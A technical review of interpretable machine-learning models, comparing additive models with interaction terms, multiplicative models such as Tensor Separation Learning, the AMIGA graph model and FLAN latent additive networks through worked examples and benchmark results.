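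With 500 features, this reduces the model from about 850 million parameters to 7.5 million for 500 curves and 500 pairs. Such a model classified 89.5% of small clothing images correctly, compared with 86.3% for the neural additive model without pairs and 91.0% for an ordinary network. Plain logistic regression beat all the other models on two of the six datasets, so the extra terms didn't help there. The method makes the model much easier to compute, but a person would still have to read 1,000 charts. Smaller versions with 50 curves and 50 pairs were less accurate on most of the datasets.

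### What remains separable

The number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of features. Thirty features have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and a hundred features have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Terms that combine more features also have fewer cases for estimating each value. If each feature has eight levels, a curve for one feature has eight values, a pairwise term has 64 and a three-way term has 512. With 10,000 cases, a three-way term has an average of about 20 cases per value.

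If a model has few interaction terms, it loses separability for individual features but keeps it between groups. Draw a line between any two features that share a term. Features that no chain of lines connects belong to different groups, and changing one group has the same effect on the sum whatever happens in the others. Within a group, the effect of moving feature i from a to b is

fᵢ(b) − fᵢ(a) + Σ [fᵢⱼ(b, xⱼ) − fᵢⱼ(a, xⱼ)],

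where the sum covers only the features j that share a pairwise term with i. Someone who wants to predict the effect needs to know the values of those partners and nothing else. Purification changes the individual charts but not this total.

The number of partners per feature is therefore a better guide to readability than the total number of terms. In a model with 30 features in 15 separate pairs, each feature's effect depends on one other feature. In a model with all 435 pairs, each effect depends on 29 others, and a user would have to consult 30 charts to predict the result of one change. Even with a single partner, the direction of an effect may be hard to predict, because the values in a heat map can rise along one row and fall along the next. Constraining a feature's whole effect to only rise or only fall would make its direction predictable again.

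Räz argues that how easily a person can read a model depends on at least four things: the number of inputs, the size of the model, the shape of the single-feature curves, and the degree and complexity of the interactions. Counting interactions is therefore not enough to judge readability, and neither is finding their highest order, because small decision trees can have high-order interactions and still be easy to read.

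Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant has a job, no unpaid debts and a long credit history. If all combinations of these conditions are equally common, a functional ANOVA splits the rule into a constant, three main effects, three pairwise terms and one three-way term, each contributing plus or minus 1/8. This description is correct, but hardly anyone would recognise the rule from it. A tree expresses the same rule with three questions, and a user can see from it that having a job makes no difference to an applicant with unpaid debts.

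Räz's point holds only for small trees, since a tree with hundreds of branches is as hard to follow as any other large model. But when a few features interact strongly, modellers can show that group as a short tree and keep the additive form for the other features. The short tree may be easier to follow than several heat maps.

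## Multiplying the effects of features instead of adding them

A heat map describes an interaction by listing its values. Some interactions follow a rule short enough to replace the list, and the simplest such rule is multiplication. Suppose a model of two yes-or-no features has these outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 1 | 3 |
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 6 |

The mixed difference is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, so no additive model can reproduce the table. Raising x₁ adds 1 to the output when x₂ is 0 and 3 when x₂ is 1, but it doubles the output in both cases. Raising x₂ always triples the output. Raising x₁ therefore always adds 0.69 to the natural logarithm of the output, and raising x₂ always adds 1.10, so the logarithm is additive.

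A function like this is separable as a product, meaning that changing one feature multiplies the output by the same factor whatever the other features are. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for a pair of features. The ratio between the outputs at two values of one feature must not depend on the other feature. In a two-by-two table without zeros, this means that both diagonals have the same product, here 1 × 6 = 2 × 3.

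Someone who sees the current output and learns that x₁ has risen can double that output to predict the new one exactly, without knowing x₂. A product therefore keeps much of the practical value of separability as long as people can see the current prediction. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can use this shortcut. Students in the study by Karlsson and colleagues did badly when features multiplied, but they had to learn the rule from examples.

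A generalised additive model with a logarithmic link is already a product of positive curves, because e^(f₁ + f₂) = e^f₁ × e^f₂. A modeller who expects a single product can therefore use this kind of model.

A single product often isn't enough to describe how features interact. Heiß and colleagues applied a version of their test to the interactions in a boosted-tree model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco. Solar radiation interacted with all six other features, but none of these interactions reached 0.9, their threshold for calling an interaction a product. The interaction with wind speed came closest, at 0.889. The test may understate how common products are, since the score also drops when features are correlated or when three or more interact.

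### One product plus one sum

If the last output in the table were 5 instead of 6, the function would be neither a sum nor a product. It would equal (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) + x₂, a product plus an additive correction. Wang (2025), in *Multiplicative-Additive Constrained Models*, uses a similar example to argue for models that contain one product of curves and one sum of curves. When all features but one are fixed, the output of such a model is

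α × u(x) + v(x) + β,

where u and v are that feature's two curves, α is the product of the other features' factors and β is the sum of their additive terms. The effect of the feature then depends on the others only through α. A reader can draw one curve for each of several values of α and see how the shape changes.

Wang plots ten such curves per feature and calls the resulting interpretability only "semi-global". The extra flexibility improved accuracy. An earlier model with only the product did no better than a polynomial additive model on diabetes data (AUC 0.849 against 0.853), but the combined model, with neural networks for the curves, beat several neural additive models, especially at predicting numbers.

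### Tensor Separation Learning

Liu and Hiabu allow several products. Their method, Tensor Separation Learning (TSL), builds a prediction from stages and adds them up. Each stage is the difference of two products:

λ₊ × p₁(x₁) × … × pₙ(xₙ) − λ₋ × q₁(x₁) × … × qₙ(xₙ)

Each p and q is a curve that depends on one feature and takes only positive values, and λ₊ and λ₋ are the weights of the two products. Each stage has its own curves and weights.

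The curves have to be positive for a reader to interpret them one at a time. If curves could be negative, a rise in the curve for x₂ would raise the product where the curve for x₁ is positive and lower it where that curve is negative. Two curves could also both change sign without altering any prediction. With positive curves, a rise in one curve always makes its product larger. But a product of positive curves can't be negative, so each stage subtracts a second product from the first to allow negative outputs.

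The fitting procedure works on what the earlier stages have left unexplained:

1. Set every curve to 1 everywhere and compute the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the current predictions. For the first stage, these are the outcomes themselves.
2. Try cutting one feature's range in two at various points. In each part, find the multiplier for each product that reduces the squared error most, within positive limits.
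3. Apply the best cut, and repeat until further cuts no longer help or their number reaches a set maximum.
4. Do all this on several hundred random resamples of the data. Discard the fits whose curves differ most from a reference fit, and average the logarithms of the rest.
5. Refit the weights of all the stages together, and start the next stage.

The table with outputs 1, 2, 3 and 6 needs only one product and two cuts, if all four cases are equally common and we ignore the limits and penalties on the multipliers. The best first cut is on x₂, with multipliers of 1.5 and 4.5. The second is on x₁, with multipliers of 2/3 and 4/3. Multiplying each x₂ multiplier by each x₁ multiplier gives exactly 1, 2, 3 and 6. A cut here applies at every value of the other features, whereas a cut in a decision tree usually affects only one branch.

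### Backbone and tilt

Liu and Hiabu rewrite the two curves of a feature, p and q, as a backbone b and a tilt t:

b = √(p × q) and t = ½ ln(p/q), so that p = b × eᵗ and q = b × e⁻ᵗ.

If p is 8 and q is 2 at some value of the feature, the backbone is 4 and the tilt is 0.69. Multiplying all the backbones gives B and adding all the tilts gives T, with the weights λ₊ and λ₋ included in both. The stage then contributes

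B × (e^T − e^−T).

B measures how active the stage is. If one feature's backbone is close to zero, the stage switches off. T determines whether the stage adds to the prediction or subtracts from it.

A negative tilt for one feature does not mean that the feature lowers the prediction, because constants can be moved between the tilts and the weights without changing any output, and the sign of the stage depends on the total. Only changes in a tilt along the feature's range are informative, and they give the direction of an effect only if the backbone stays constant. A rise in the backbone makes a positive contribution larger and a negative one more negative, so whether it raises or lowers the prediction depends on T and therefore on the other features.

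### Why the charts match the curves

Partial dependence normally hides interactions, but for a single product it gives each feature's whole curve. Take the product λ × p₁(x₁) × … × pₙ(xₙ) and average it over all features except feature j. The factor pⱼ(xⱼ) does not vary in this average, so it can come outside:

PDⱼ(xⱼ) = λ × pⱼ(xⱼ) × (average of the product of the other curves) = Cⱼ × pⱼ(xⱼ).

The constant Cⱼ does not depend on xⱼ. The features don't need to be independent, because the average uses the same cases for every value of xⱼ.

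If the four cases in the table are equally common, the partial dependence of x₁ goes from 2 to 4, and that of x₂ from 1.5 to 4.5. Each of the four outputs equals the product of the matching values divided by 3. For example, 4 × 4.5 / 3 = 6. Every product in a TSL model can be rebuilt from its charts this way, with one constant per product. In a summary for lay readers, Liu and Hiabu therefore describe the charts as the model itself, not an approximation of it.

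The derivation works for negative curves too, but then Cⱼ can be zero, which makes the chart flat. Liu and Hiabu built an example with three independent features, where 1 + x₃ averages zero and the output is x₁² × x₂ × (1 + x₃) plus a little noise. They tuned TSL, XGBoost and an explainable boosting machine with 20,000 trials each, and all three had nearly flat partial dependence for x₁, even though x₁ strongly affects the output. But the first stage of TSL has separate charts for the positive and negative products, and both show the curve of x₁², which cancels only when one chart is subtracted from the other.

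In the first-stage charts, x₁ and x₂ also appear to set the size of the output, while x₃ sets its sign, which flips at x₃ = −1. Liu and Hiabu read the first stage this way, which is correct for that stage but not for the whole function. In their data, x₂ is positive in about a quarter of cases, and the sign of the output is then reversed, so a reader who stopped at the first stage would get the role of x₂ wrong. The second stage presumably corrects for this reversal.

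An older type of separable model, which allows negative curves, recovered the formula with a single product. Its error was 0.261, close to the 0.25 that the noise makes unavoidable. The fitted factors were −11.84, −0.57x₁², −0.45x₂ and −0.33(1 + x₃), and their four minus signs cancel. The reader has to combine all the signs before interpreting any of them, but has only three curves to read. The researchers had restricted this model to polynomial curves, which suited the formula.

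### What is lost with several products

With more than one product, a feature no longer has a constant effect on the output, even as a ratio. Suppose a change in one feature doubles the positive product of a stage and triples the negative one. If the products start at 10 and 2, the stage's contribution rises from 8 to 14. If they start at 10 and 6, it falls from 4 to 2. The change multiplies each product by the same factor in both cases, but we can't predict the size or direction of its effect on the total from that feature alone.

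A user who knows the current size of every product can still calculate the effect of a change. If the change multiplies a product of size P by r, it adds (r − 1) × P to that product. The user adds up these amounts for the positive products and subtracts those for the negative ones. This requires one size for a single product, up to four for two stages and up to 20 for ten stages. The sizes summarise all the other features, so using them can be easier than consulting dozens of heat maps, but a ten-stage model with eight features has up to 160 curves.

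The stages add up exactly to the prediction, but they have to be read together because the first stage alone can be misleading. In a model of California house prices, the first stage overprices inland places that share a longitude with one expensive area and a latitude with another, as an additive model would. Later stages subtract the excess. In a larger model, the first stage contributed $298,745 to the prediction for one desert district, and the third contributed −$115,753. The final prediction was $149,491, and the true median price was $141,500.

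The curves may also not be unique. If the data cover only some combinations of two features, one curve can be made larger and the other smaller in one region without changing any prediction for the cases in the data. Liu and Hiabu fitted a stage 389 times to resamples of one artificial dataset and found two clearly different sets of backbone curves that fitted about equally well. Their procedure kept 39 of the fits, all with similar shapes, so the published chart looks stable, but this doesn't show that the discarded set is wrong.

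### How many products a model needs

Liu and Hiabu prove that when all the features range from 0 to 1, a sum of r products can approximate certain functions with a root mean square error of at most 2M/√r. M is the integral of the absolute value of the function's mixed derivative, taken once with respect to every feature, and quadrupling the number of products halves the bound. A greedy procedure builds the sum by always adding the best next product.

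The theorem requires M to be finite, which becomes a stricter condition as the number of features grows. It also requires the function to be zero whenever any feature is zero. The only additive function of two or more features that meets this second condition is the one that is zero everywhere, so x₁ + x₂, for example, fails it.

The limit can also be very loose. For x₁ × x₂, M is 1. If the inputs are evenly spread, predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1/3. The theorem guarantees a smaller error only with more than 36 products, even though a single product matches the function exactly. The theorem also doesn't cover how much data a model needs to find the right products.

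The benchmark results are more useful for choosing the number of stages. Liu and Hiabu compared TSL with other methods on 27 datasets with numerical outcomes, using one train-test split for each. Among the models they classed as interpretable, the older separable model did best on 13 datasets. TSL and the explainable boosting machine each did best on five, and TSL's five wins all came from versions with up to ten stages.

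| Test error (lower is better) | Social mobility | California house prices | Miami house prices | Red wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 20.21 | 48,866 | 91,777 | 0.599 |
| Older separable model, up to 2 products | 7.73 | 195,728 | 95,687 | 0.614 |
| Older separable model, up to 10 products | 22.88 | 62,162 | 99,427 | 0.611 |
| TSL, up to 2 stages | 9.87 | 54,558 | 94,467 | 0.621 |
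| TSL, up to 10 stages | 9.48 | 49,376 | 89,693 | 0.644 |
| Best black-box model | 17.65 | 44,971 | 82,325 | 0.541 |

Earlier research had found that effects in the social mobility data are additive on the log scale, which explains why products work so well there. On other data, TSL often needs many stages to be accurate. Across the 27 datasets, TSL had a lower error than the explainable boosting machine on 14 when allowed up to ten stages, but on only seven when allowed up to two. The smaller version, which a person might realistically read, is therefore usually less accurate than an additive model with pairwise terms. Liu and Hiabu themselves consider the explainable boosting machine stronger on largely additive problems.

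The evidence for requiring positive curves is also mixed. With four products in total, TSL had a lower error than a version with unrestricted curves on the social mobility data (9.87 against 10.58), but a higher error on data about the energy efficiency of buildings (0.587 against 0.397).

### Multiplying two sums in a graph model

Products can also keep a model with many pairwise interactions small. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, use them for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Their model, AMIGA, describes each node by its features x, such as the type of atom, and by its motif counts c. A motif is a small pattern of links, such as a triangle, that occurs more often in the training graphs than in randomly rewired versions of them. Each node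 receives the score

F(x) + S(c) + A(x) × B(c),

and the model adds up the scores of all nodes. F and A are sums with one curve per feature, and S and B are sums with one curve per motif. Multiplying out A × B gives a term for every pair of a feature and a motif. With seven features and seven motifs, 14 curves determine all 49 pairwise terms.

Separate heat maps could represent many more kinds of interaction, but they would be harder to use. In AMIGA, changing a node's features from x to x′ changes its score by F(x′) − F(x) + [A(x′) − A(x)] × B(c). A user therefore needs only one number, B(c), to account for all the motifs.

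An earlier graph model multiplied a function of the features by a function of distance in the graph, without separate terms for each. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate the problem by multiplying 3 + x by 2 + u. The product, 6 + 2x + 3u + xu, mixes a constant, two main effects and an interaction. AMIGA shifts A and B so that each averages zero over the training data. If x and u average zero, the interaction is xu, while 2x and 3u belong in F and S. This applies purification to a product and makes F, S and A × B unique as whole functions, although different sets of curves can still divide the interaction differently among the pairs.

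The researchers trained versions without some of the parts to test what each one contributes. Two of the datasets were artificial graphs with planted house-shaped motifs. In one, the outcome was the sum of the node features inside the houses, and in the other it was the number of houses.

| Parts of the model | Sum of features in houses (error) | Number of houses (error) | Mutagenic molecules (AUC) |
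|---|---|---|---|
| F | 449.5 | 5.15 | 0.755 |
| F + S | 462.4 | 0.010 | 0.800 |
| F + A × B | 10.4 | 5.15 | 0.801 |
| F + S + A × B | 4.2 | 0.009 | 0.828 |

The large gains on the artificial outcomes are unsurprising, because those outcomes depend on exactly the parts that the model provides. Real molecules are a harder test. AMIGA beat the earlier graph model on eight of ten benchmarks, but ordinary graph networks were more accurate on most real data. On the mutagenic molecules, the best ordinary network had an AUC of 0.868. The gap was much larger for the polarisability of small molecules, where AMIGA's average error was 3.35 and the best network's was 0.44.

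The model's explanations are exact. For one molecule, the total score was −2.16, where negative values favour predicting that it is mutagenic. The interaction part contributed −2.25, and −1.92 of this came from three bromine atoms that were each part of the same motif. But a chemist can't always use the motif curves to predict the effect of changing a molecule. Linking the two ends of a three-node path creates a triangle and removes the path, so at least two motif counts change at once. Replacing one atom with another is easier to interpret, because the motifs ignore atom type and all the counts stay the same.

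## Summing one hidden vector per feature before a neural network

The models that multiply curves fix in advance how features may combine. A modeller can instead leave the combining to a neural network and keep the features apart until that point. This is the idea behind the Feature-wise Latent Additive Network (FLAN), which Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2021. It computes

f(x) = ψ(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ)).

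Each φᵢ is a neural network that takes one feature and returns a hidden vector, a list of D numbers that the model uses internally. The model adds these vectors coordinate by coordinate. A readout network ψ turns the total into the output, and training adjusts all the networks together.

A GAM also adds up one function per feature, but each function returns a single number, and only a fixed link function follows the sum. FLAN sums vectors of D numbers and passes the result to a learned readout network, which need not be monotonic. This lets FLAN represent interactions between features, which a neural additive model can't do because it has no network after the sum.

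### The same vector with different effects

The rent model with an interaction, 200 + 12 × area − 5 × minutes − 0.1 × area × minutes, can be written as a FLAN with D = 2. An area of 50 square metres becomes the vector (50, 0), and a distance of 20 minutes becomes (0, 20). Their sum is (50, 20), and a readout that applies the formula to this sum returns 600 euros.

| Distance | Hidden sum at 50 m² | Hidden sum at 60 m² | Change in hidden sum | Change in rent |
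|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | (50, 20) | (60, 20) | (10, 0) | +100 euros |
| 60 minutes | (50, 60) | (60, 60) | (10, 0) | +60 euros |

Ten extra square metres always add the same vector to the hidden sum, so area is separable up to the sum. The effect of area on the rent still depends on the distance.

Nguyen and colleagues claim that a user can analyse each feature's contribution "without being concerned about interactions", and that the model learns interactions. These claims can't both be exactly true of the model's output, because if every feature's contribution to the output is separable, the features don't interact.

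The first author later conceded this in the slides for a talk. *Constrained Neural Networks for increased transparency* (Nguyen, 2022) lists exact separability and predictability as things FLAN gives up in exchange for accuracy on complex data. The journal version of the paper, *FLAN* (Nguyen, Vasilaki and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023), calls the reading of single features only approximate, but keeps the sentence about not being concerned about interactions.

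### The appeal to the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem

Summing the vectors might seem to destroy information that the readout needs. To answer this worry, Nguyen and colleagues cite a theorem that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1957. Any continuous function of n numbers between 0 and 1 has the form

f(x) = Φ₁(s₁) + Φ₂(s₂) + … + Φ₂ₙ₊₁(s₂ₙ₊₁),

where each s is itself a sum of n continuous curves, one per feature. This is a FLAN whose hidden vectors have 2n + 1 coordinates and whose readout applies one curve to each coordinate and adds up the results. Nguyen and colleagues allow any readout network, since the outer sum would not separate the effects of the features anyway.

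Researchers have disputed for decades whether the theorem matters for neural networks. *Representation Properties of Networks* (Girosi and Poggio, 1989) called it irrelevant. *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* (Kurkova, 1991) summarises the earlier paper's two objections. The first is that the inner curves are extremely jagged, unlike anything a practical network computes. The second is that the outer curves depend on the particular function f, so no formula with a fixed set of adjustable parameters covers them.

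Kurkova replied that both difficulties disappear if the network only has to approximate f. The jagged curves are limits of smoother, staircase-like curves, which ordinary network units can build. She proved that a network of this kind can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Other researchers had already shown by different methods that a network with one fewer layer is enough, but she argued that her direct construction helps estimate how many units a network needs.

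That number can be enormous. *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) states that standard methods need on the order of mᵈ parameters to approximate functions of d features to within about 1/m, even if the functions have no sudden jumps. With ten features and m = 10, that is ten billion. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a network of practical size can learn a given function from a limited amount of data.

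The theorem also gives no reason to expect readable hidden vectors. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, states a version in which the same inner curves work for every continuous function of n features. A model of rents and a model of pneumonia risk with the same number of features, on the same scale, could then have identical hidden vectors and differ only in the readout.

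Schmidt-Hieber gives a more extreme construction in which each feature contributes a single number. For two features, the construction interleaves their decimal digits. If x₁ is 0.27 and x₂ is 0.94, the first contributes 0.2070 and the second 0.0904. The sum, 0.2974, contains all the digits of both, so a suitable readout can recover the features and compute any function of them.

Each feature contributes separately to this sum, but the sum is useless to a reader. When x₂ is 0, raising x₁ from 0.48 to 0.49 raises the sum by 0.001, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.50 raises the sum by 0.091. The readout has to undo these jumps. Schmidt-Hieber's improved version makes the readout continuous whenever f is, but the inner function still jumps. He shows that a deep network can approximate this version, using most of its layers for the inner function.

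### A simpler argument from the size of the hidden vector

A much easier argument shows that the sum need not lose any information. If the hidden vector has at least as many coordinates as there are features, each feature network can copy its input into a separate coordinate, as in the rent example. The hidden sum is then the original input, and the readout can be any function of it.

This settles what FLAN can represent, but it also weakens the case for its interpretability. Any ordinary neural network becomes a FLAN if a modeller puts these trivial feature networks in front of it, so the architecture alone can't make a model easier to read than a black box.

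If the hidden vectors have fewer coordinates than there are numerical features, and the feature networks are continuous, then at least two different inputs have the same sum, and the readout gives them the same output. Yes-or-no features need fewer coordinates. For example, three of them can share a single coordinate if they add 1, 2 and 4 to it when the answer is yes, because every combination then has a different total.

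The models in the journal article are smaller than the simple argument requires. One maps 117 gene measurements to 24 coordinates. Another divides each skin image into 49 patches of 48 numbers each, and uses 256 coordinates for the resulting 2,352 numbers. These models may still work well, because a prediction rarely depends on every detail of the input, but nothing guarantees that they can represent every possible interaction.

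Mathematicians have studied the same issue for Deep Sets, a 2017 design for inputs whose order doesn't matter, such as a set of points. *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) gives the Deep Sets formula as ρ(Σ φ(s)), where φ turns each element s into a hidden vector and ρ is the readout. FLAN may use a different network for each feature, but Deep Sets uses the same φ for every element. It can't give each element its own coordinate, because φ's input doesn't identify which element is which.

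Summing powers of the elements solves this problem. For the set {2, 5} and φ(s) = (s, s²), the hidden sum is (7, 29). The product of the two elements is (7² − 29)/2 = 10, and 2 and 5 are the only two numbers with sum 7 and product 10. In general, the sums of the first N powers determine any set of N numbers.

*On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) proves that N coordinates are also necessary if φ and ρ are continuous and the design has to cover every continuous function on sets of N numbers. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) shows that allowing a small error doesn't remove this requirement. *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) shows that when each element is itself a list of numbers, like an image patch, the required number of coordinates grows at most polynomially with the number of elements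 and the length of the lists. These results concern what the readout can recover, not whether a person can read the vectors.

### Estimating an effect from one vector alone

To study a feature, Nguyen and colleagues suggest running the readout on its hidden vector alone. Write zᵢ for this vector and z* for the sum of the other features' vectors. The change in the output when feature i joins the others is

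Δ = ψ(z* + zᵢ) − ψ(z*),

and the proposed estimate of Δ is ψ(zᵢ).

Their justification uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function using its slope at one point. If J contains the slopes of ψ at z*, then Δ equals J × zᵢ plus a remainder. For a linear readout without a constant, the slopes are the same everywhere, the remainder is zero, and ψ(zᵢ) equals J × zᵢ. The estimate should therefore be good if the readout is close to linear.

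The original paper related the remainder to the size of z*, and the journal version corrected this to the size of zᵢ. The Taylor step is therefore most reliable for features with short vectors. FLAN uses the length of a feature's vector as its importance score, so the step is least reliable for the features FLAN ranks highest. Even for short vectors, Δ and ψ(zᵢ) can still differ, because Δ depends on the slopes at z*, while ψ(zᵢ) depends on how the readout behaves near zero.

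If the estimate were exact for every input, each output would be ψ(zᵢ) plus a term that doesn't depend on feature i, so every feature would be separable. The method is therefore exact for every input only if a neural additive model could compute the same function.

The error can be large. In the rent example, running the readout on (50, 0) gives 800 euros, and subtracting the constant of 200 gives a corrected estimate of 600 euros for area. But adding the area vector to the distance vector raises the output by only 500 euros at 20 minutes from the centre and 300 euros at 60 minutes. The estimate is right only for a flat at the centre.

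A readout that multiplies two coordinates makes the estimate fail completely. Suppose the features are yes-or-no, with vectors (x₁, 0) and (0, x₂), and the readout returns the product of the two coordinates. If both features are 1, then:

- the readout on feature 1 alone gives 1 × 0 = 0,
- the readout on feature 2 alone gives 0 × 1 = 0,
- the readout on the sum (1, 1) gives 1 × 1 = 1.

Each feature appears to do nothing, although removing either one would change the output from 1 to 0. The Taylor expansion gives the correct change, because the slope along the first coordinate is 1 when x₂ is 1. The error comes from replacing that slope with the readout's slope near zero, which is 0.

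The estimate can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the readout returns z₁ − 2z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are now the two coordinates. Feature 1 alone gives an output of 1, but when feature 2 is also present, adding feature 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1.

### Arbitrary offsets

Another problem arises even without interactions, because a modeller can add any fixed vector to one feature's hidden vector and subtract it from another's without changing any prediction. In the rent model, area could have the vector (area, 60) and distance the vector (0, minutes − 60). The sums are the same as before, but for a flat of 50 square metres, applying the readout to area's vector alone now gives 200 euros. That is just the constant, so the estimated effect of area falls from 600 euros to zero. The vector's length also rises from 50 to about 78.

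Training doesn't directly favour any of these versions, because the predictions depend only on the sums. Centring, which fixes the heights of the curves in a GAM, would help here too. The modeller subtracts each hidden vector's average over the training data and adds the sum of these averages back as a constant inside the readout. Running the readout on one feature's centred vector then gives the prediction with all the other vectors at their averages. This still shows the feature's effect in only one setting, but the result doesn't depend on which version training happened to produce.

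Centring also keeps the readout's inputs closer to those it was trained on. The readout is normally trained on sums of all the vectors, so a single uncentred vector may lie far from any training input.

A more reliable method is to compute the change for the case at hand. If s is the current hidden sum, moving feature i from a to b changes the output by exactly

ψ(s + φᵢ(b) − φᵢ(a)) − ψ(s).

Offsets cancel in this formula. Computing it requires running only one feature network and the readout, so checking separability by testing the same change in many settings takes little compute.

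The published examples show why such a check is necessary. In the journal article, a FLAN that sorts blood cells into seven classes gives one cell a 0.30 probability of being a CD8+ T cell, a type of immune cell. The article also lists the predictions for seven important genes, each run alone. MALAT1 and B2M favour a class that includes natural killer cells, with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.47, but the full model gives this class only 0.11. The seven genes' probabilities for CD8+ range from 0.24 to 0.42 and add up to 2.17, so they can't be contributions to the final 0.30. Nguyen and colleagues interpret each of the seven as strong evidence for CD8+.

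An appendix to the 2021 paper covers a model that predicts whether an immune receptor binds to a protein fragment. Nguyen and colleagues found signs that this model's readout was highly nonlinear. Important positions seemed irrelevant to the final prediction, and a linear readout performed poorly. They concluded that nobody should use the one-feature estimate on this model.

### Accuracy in 2021

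The original experiments covered tables, images and text. Each square patch of an image was a feature, as was each word in the news and film reviews.

| Task | FLAN | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (AUC) | 0.950 | Logistic regression 0.873, explainable boosting machine 0.941, plain network 0.937 |
| High income (AUC) | 0.880 | Logistic regression 0.892, explainable boosting machine 0.893, plain network 0.874 |
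| Handwritten digits, MNIST (accuracy) | 99.05% | Standard image network 99.2% |
| Bird species, CUB (accuracy) | 71.53% | 84.5% to 91.3% |
| News topics, AG News (accuracy) | 91.2% | Older text networks 90.5% to 93.8%, pretrained language model 95.6% |
| Film reviews, IMDb (accuracy) | 85.2% | Older text networks 79.5% to 86.5%, pretrained language model 96.8% |

The heart disease result shows that FLAN can learn more than a linear model. Its lead of 0.013 over a plain network is smaller than the standard deviation of either model's scores over ten runs (0.019 and 0.023), so the result doesn't show an advantage over that network. FLAN beats the explainable boosting machine by only 0.009, so higher-order interactions may add little here. On two of the four tabular datasets, logistic regression did better than FLAN. Nguyen describes the tabular experiments as a sanity check and says that FLAN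 isn't needed for such data.

Digits are a better demonstration, since linear models reach at most 94% on them. The bird and film-review results show the limits of the approach. The competing bird models had first learned from a large collection of other images, while the best FLANs used only some layers of such a model inside their patch networks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that FLAN therefore had to learn the interactions between patches almost from scratch, with only 11,700 images of 200 species.

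Lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the cause. Some FLANs classified 100% of the training examples correctly for digits, news and film reviews, and 94% for birds, but did poorly on new examples. They could memorise combinations of features without finding patterns that generalise. Arguments about what a network can represent don't show whether it will learn such patterns.

The 2023 article tested FLAN on biological data, where the results were more even. FLAN had an AUC of 0.997 on the blood cells, compared with 0.982 for logistic regression and 0.998 for a support vector machine, an older nonlinear method. On skin images it reached 0.901, slightly above standard image networks at 0.886 to 0.899 and below the best automatically designed model at 0.925. It scored 0.855 on new immune receptors but only 0.558, close to guessing, when the protein fragments were new as well. The specialised models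 did little better, at 0.564.

### Do long vectors mark important features?

Nguyen and colleagues tested the importance scores with two measures of faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Monotonicity measures whether predictions become more uncertain when important features are missing, and higher values are better. Non-sensitivity counts mismatches between the features that receive no importance and those that have no influence, so lower values are better. They compared the scores with those from three standard methods that use the slopes of the trained network.

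| Measure | Data | Length of FLAN's vectors | Slope-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Immune receptors | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Monotonicity | Digits | 0.10 | 0.15 to 0.16 |
| Monotonicity | Birds | 0.02 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Monotonicity | News | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Non-sensitivity | Immune receptors | 52.9 | 23.5 to 25.2 |
| Non-sensitivity | Digits | 483 | 1.8 to 169 |
| Non-sensitivity | News | 11.7 | 10.6 to 42.2 |

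Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor image scores to the patches, since every pixel in a patch receives the same importance even if some have no influence. This explanation is reasonable for images, but it can't account for the results on the immune receptor data, which have no patches. On those data, FLAN's non-sensitivity was about twice that of the other methods, though the scores varied widely between runs.

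The skin images gave a more favourable result. Removing the patches with the longest vectors reduced the model's accuracy more than removing the patches that the slope-based methods ranked highest. But removing a patch meant dropping its vector from the sum, and dropping a long vector changes the sum a lot. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from giving the readout a sum unlike those it was trained on. Replacing a patch of the lesion with healthy skin would test more directly whether the patch matters.

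None of these measures involves people. The 2021 paper includes plans for user studies, and the 2023 article still lists them as future work. Nguyen asks in the slides whether the model is really interpretable and calls such studies necessary. The what-if task with the other features hidden would suit FLAN well because it would show whether users mistake separate vectors for separate effects.

### Later models with more constrained vectors

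Two later models keep one hidden representation per feature but restrict how the model uses it. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, send each feature's hidden vector to two places. A small network turns it into a curve for that feature, and a transformer, a network that lets all the vectors influence one another, handles the interactions. Their model, NAMformer, adds up the curves and the transformer's output:

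prediction = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G(x₁, …, xₙ).

G could in principle do all the predicting and leave the curves meaningless. To prevent this, training randomly switches off parts of the sum. Sometimes only one curve remains and has to predict the outcome alone, which pushes it towards the average outcome for each value of its feature. Single-feature predictions therefore have a definite meaning, unlike FLAN's. Thielmann and colleagues report that the model matches the accuracy of a comparable transformer without the curves.

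That meaning differs from the effect of changing the feature. In the invented data on six flats, central and distant flats had the same average rent, so a curve predicting rent from location alone would be flat, even though location affects rent when size is held fixed. The full effect of changing a feature also includes the change in G, which can depend on all the other features.

*D-LIM* (Wang, Allauzen and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast microbes grow when two genes carry mutations, and gives each gene its own coordinate. The model learns one number for each mutation, its position on that gene's coordinate, and a neural network predicts growth from the two positions. The model never adds the two genes' numbers together, so no offset can pass from one gene to the other. With two genes, a reader can plot the network's whole output as a surface, with each mutation at a position along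 one axis.

For two genes that help bacteria digest a sugar, the surface showed that growth falls once the first gene's coordinate passes a certain point. This fits a known mechanism in which a product of the first enzyme builds up and becomes toxic. The model predicted the interactions between mutations with a correlation of 0.98, the same as a model that sums unrestricted hidden vectors, as FLAN does. When Wang and colleagues retrained their model 30 times on simulated and real data, the learned coordinates were similar across runs.

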